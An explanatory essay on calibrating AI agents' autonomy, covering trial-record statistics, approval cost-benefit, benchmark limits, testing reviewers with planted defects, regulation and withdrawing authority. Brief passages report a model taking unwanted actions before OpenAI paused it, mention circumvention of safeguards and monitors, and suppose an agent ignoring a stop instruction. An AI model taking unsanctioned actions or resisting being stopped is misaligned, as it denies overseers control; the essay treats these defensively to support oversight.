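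Jarmak recommends keeping a separate record of an agent's performance for each class of action. She argues that hundreds of clean restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace credentials, where a mistake could lock engineers out of the systems they need for recovery. For actions that are irreversible or could cause widespread damage, she would always require a person's approval, however clean the record. Her own policy lets agents restart services freely but requires confirmation before every branch deletion or force-push. She offers this policy as an example and does not claim that the same classification would suit another company.

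### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the shop's agent has done an operation 300 times without a failure. If the trials were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives roughly this limit. The agent may well be much more reliable than that, but 300 trials are too few to show it.

The trials also have to differ from one another. Cleaning up the same database table 300 times is much weaker evidence than cleaning up 300 different tables, because an agent that succeeds on one table once will probably succeed on it every time. A trial counts only if someone checked the outcome. As Jarmak points out, a restart has not succeeded if the service never becomes healthy again, even if the command finishes without an error.

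Approval rates don't show whether an agent's work turned out well, so they are a poor substitute for checking outcomes. Jarmak describes an article by practitioner Bala Priya C that proposes giving an agent more authority once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. The article reports no measurements to support that threshold. An agent can also reach a high approval rate by luck if people have reviewed only a few proposals. If they approve 9 out of 10, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, whereas with 90 out of 100 the range narrows to about 82% to 95%.

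An agent's approval rate can overstate how reliable it would be without review. If a reviewer corrects the target database in every request before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but without those corrections the agent would have changed the wrong database every time. The organisation should therefore record what reviewers changed, along with the requests they rejected or never answered.

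### When approval is worth its cost

Asking for approval pays for itself if

failure rate × share of failures the reviewer catches × cost of a failure > cost of approval.

Suppose the agent has rebuilt the staging copy 300 times and changed the structure of a test database 300 times, all without a failure. A failed rebuild costs the shop $200 of an engineer's time. A failed change to the live database would cost $500,000 in lost orders, refunds and repairs. An engineer, at $100 an hour, spends six minutes on each approval and catches half of the failures. These figures are illustrative, and the table uses the highest failure rate consistent with 300 trials without a failure.

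| Per 1,000 operations | Rebuild the staging copy | Change the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss without approval | $2,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Loss that approval prevents | $1,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Cost of approval | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Approval costs ten times what it saves for the staging copy, but saves 250 times what it costs for the live database. The agent has the same record on both operations, so the difference comes entirely from the cost of a failure.

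The true failure rate may be well below 1%, but approval of database changes would still pay for itself unless the agent failed less than once in 25,000 changes. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 75,000 trials without a failure, or more than 700 years at two live changes a week. Tests on copies of the database would be quicker, but they might miss faults that appear only with live customers. Jarmak likewise concludes that, where failures are rare and severe, an organisation's own record cannot justify wider autonomy for some actions, even if every outcome has been good.

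For the staging copy, approval is no longer worth requiring once the failure rate is below 10%, and about 30 varied clean trials are enough to show that. Before the trials begin, the shop can write down two rules: the agent may rebuild the staging copy without approval and report afterwards once it has completed 30 clean rebuilds, and database changes always need approval, however many have gone well. Written rules prevent an engineer in a hurry from quietly lowering the standard after a good month.

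Approval still leaves expected losses of up to $2.5 million per 1,000 database changes, so it should not be the only safeguard. If a rehearsed restore cut the cost of a failure to $20,000, the expected loss without approval would fall from $5 million to $200,000. The shop could also have the agent only suggest changes and let engineers make them. But engineers make mistakes too, so the shop should first compare their failure rate with the agent's on similar changes.

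The expected-loss calculation leaves out the cost of waiting for approval. Waiting can be expensive during an outage, when ten minutes without a working checkout would lose the shop about 70 orders. The calculation also treats one loss of $500,000 as equal to 2,500 losses of $200. A small company that could survive the small losses but not the large one should be more cautious than the formula implies.

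### When past trials stop counting

An agent's track record applies only to the agent as it was configured at the time. Jarmak says that changing the model version, the instructions or the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it) reopens the question of how far to trust the agent. A newer model may do worse at the one operation the organisation cares about, and a new version of a database tool might delete data by default where the old version only hid it.

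A model can change without its product name changing. In a forum comment about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Barry points out that some outside testers, including METR, used an early version that seems notably less capable than the one launched on 7 April 2026. A customer who applied those results to the launched model would have been relying on tests of an earlier version.

A change of task matters at least as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. A manager who had seen an agent monitor training runs well for months would have had little reason to let it launch them.

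Old records can also understate an agent's ability. OpenAI estimates that the success rate on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A team that rejected agents for such work in the spring should have tested them again by the autumn.

An organisation can save several hundred varied tasks with known correct results and run them in an isolated copy of its systems whenever the agent's model, tools or instructions change. The agent drops back one level of autonomy until the results are in. The organisation should decide beforehand which changes, such as a spelling correction in the instructions, are too small to justify discarding the agent's whole track record.

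### Why the success bar matters

An organisation without its own record of an agent's performance may rely on published tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. This figure indicates the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work unattended.

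In May 2026 METR estimated this horizon at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview at 50% success. That figure is a lower limit because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. At 80% success, the horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The horizon is therefore at least five times as long for a buyer who accepts failure half the time as for one who accepts it a fifth of the time.

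Even an 80% success rate is far too low for an agent that changes a live database unchecked. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, and a curve through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes reaches 99% at about four minutes. This is only a rough illustration, since extending a curve that far is unreliable, but a 50% horizon of 16 hours is clearly no guide to what the model can do when it must almost always succeed.

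Average success rates also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company cannot tell from the average which group its operation falls into, but it can find out by testing the agent on it repeatedly with varied cases.

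Work inside a company is often harder to specify than a test. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and has found that agents did worse on messier ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covered METR's newer evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these included longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

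In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates from companies' internal data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks that take people only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so it is his own estimate. The companies also timed tasks differently from METR, which uses skilled people who are new to the work. Someone who knows the system may finish the same task much faster, which accounts for part of the gap between these figures and METR's.

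### Testing the human check

The worked example assumed that the engineer catches half of the failures. The shop can measure her actual catch rate by planting known defects in the requests she reviews. Where possible, the defects should come from the shop's own past incidents, such as a discount applied twice or a deletion aimed at the wrong table, and each should be hidden in an otherwise ordinary request. A colleague keeps the list, and the toolchain blocks every planted change from going live even if the engineer approves it.

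Staff should know that defects are sometimes planted in requests to test reviewers, but not when. The defects should be rare, because a reviewer who sees one every morning will look harder than she normally would. The organisation should also count how many sound requests she rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch every defect.

Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted defects, or 70%, over three months. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so the shop should plan for the lower figure. If reviewers caught only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, approval would prevent about $700,000 of the $5 million expected loss in the worked example, leaving $4.3 million. The shop would then have to improve the check or reduce the agent's authority. Punishing reviewers for low scores would probably encourage them to warn one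 another about the tests.

Teams can also use planted defects to test whether a change to the review process helps. Jarmak describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 developers searched more, checked more and repaired code better when told that a machine had written it, though their mental workload rose. She suggests measuring whether labelling machine-written code helps a team's own reviewers find planted defects, since people may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change.

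Even careful review is useless if a rejection doesn't block the action. Jarmak found that missing components in her own approval queue let scripts bypass the step where they should have waited for a person's approval. Another of her checks stopped working when a program it depended on was missing. The shop can test for such failures in an isolated copy of its system by having an engineer reject one harmless request and let another expire, then confirming that neither goes ahead by any route. It should then repeat the test with the approval service switched off.

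Jarmak uses Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to stop or change the action, see the relevant evidence in time, be free to use her own judgement, and intend to do the job. These conditions make a useful checklist, although Sterz and colleagues have not tested them empirically. An engineer with 80 requests waiting and a manager asking why the release is late may not be free to use her own judgement, even if she has every permission she needs.

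### What official texts require and advise

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties, and the earliest will apply from December 2027.

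Most coding agents probably fall outside Article 14. Broadly, the Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. An AI system that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, and an agent that acts as a safety component in running an electricity network might be. An agent that deploys an online shop's code is not high-risk merely because a mistake could ruin the shop. Classification depends on the agent's intended purpose, so a company unsure whether its agent is high-risk needs legal advice.

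National cybersecurity agencies have published non-binding advice that covers agents more directly. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the United States' civilian cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the guidance recommends building in security controls from the start and deploying agents gradually, beginning with lower-risk tasks.

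PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) describes stricter advice, under which organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A progressive approach implies that agents may eventually take on riskier work, so the summaries seem to differ on how far an organisation may go. On either reading, the shop should begin with help pages and the staging copy, and giving an agent full control of the live database would go against the advice.

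Requiring a person to oversee an agent does not ensure that the person can do it. Jarmak cites a 2022 study in which Ben Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the tasks those policies gave them. Jarmak notes that code review may be easier than many of those tasks, since a reviewer can read the exact change, run tests and delay the merge. Even so, a company can comply with an oversight rule on paper while its reviewers miss most of the defects planted to test them.

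### Withdrawing authority

An organisation should also decide in advance when to reduce an agent's authority. If an operation's failures do little harm, the organisation can allow for a few that happen by chance. Suppose it accepts a failure rate of 1% for rebuilding the staging copy. Four or more failures in 100 attempts would then happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so four is a reasonable trigger for requiring approval again while engineers investigate. But one failed change to the live database should be enough to limit the agent to making suggestions.

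OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work by itself for long periods. OpenAI paused access after the model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not captured. It then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep following instructions over longer sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session so far, rather than each action separately, and can pause it.

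OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and kept monitoring the model. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access.

This is the company's own account, and it includes no detection rate for the new safeguards. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, and a few weeks without incident are limited evidence. OpenAI's approach is still a good example. It had restricted access from the start, so it could pause the model without stopping much of the company's work, and it tested the safeguards against the failures that had caused the pause before restoring access.

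An organisation needs to settle a few practical details before it has to switch the agent off. Any engineer on call should be able to disable the agent's credential without asking a manager, because the agent might not follow an instruction to stop. Someone also has to know how to find and finish any job the agent leaves half done, such as a database change that has reached two servers out of five. Switching the agent off for an hour every few months would show whether these arrangements work.

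### Keeping people able to do the work

An organisation cannot easily withdraw authority from an agent if nobody else can do the job. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills applies, because one that delegates an operation completely may discover during an outage that its engineers have forgotten how to do it.

The simplest remedy is to keep some of the work for people. If the shop rolls back 60 releases a year, it could give every sixth rollback to an engineer. Five engineers would do two each, which is probably too few to stay quick, so the shop would add drills. Four times a year, each engineer could spend an hour with the agent switched off, diagnosing a planted fault on a staging copy, rolling back the release and restoring some data. The drills would take 20 hours a year in total and cost $2,000 at the rate in the worked example.

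The organisation should time the drills and compare the results with times from before it adopted the agent. If a rollback that once took 10 minutes now takes 40, engineers need more practice, or the organisation should stop assuming they can step in quickly. How often engineers need to practise is not well established, and it probably varies with the operation, so each team's own times are a better guide than a fixed schedule.

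Engineers who approve an agent's work also need practice. Jarmak suggests asking reviewers to predict which resources an action will affect and how they would undo it, before showing them the answer. An engineer who cannot explain how to undo a database change should not approve it. New engineers at the shop could make several such changes by hand, with a colleague watching, before they approve any of the agent's.
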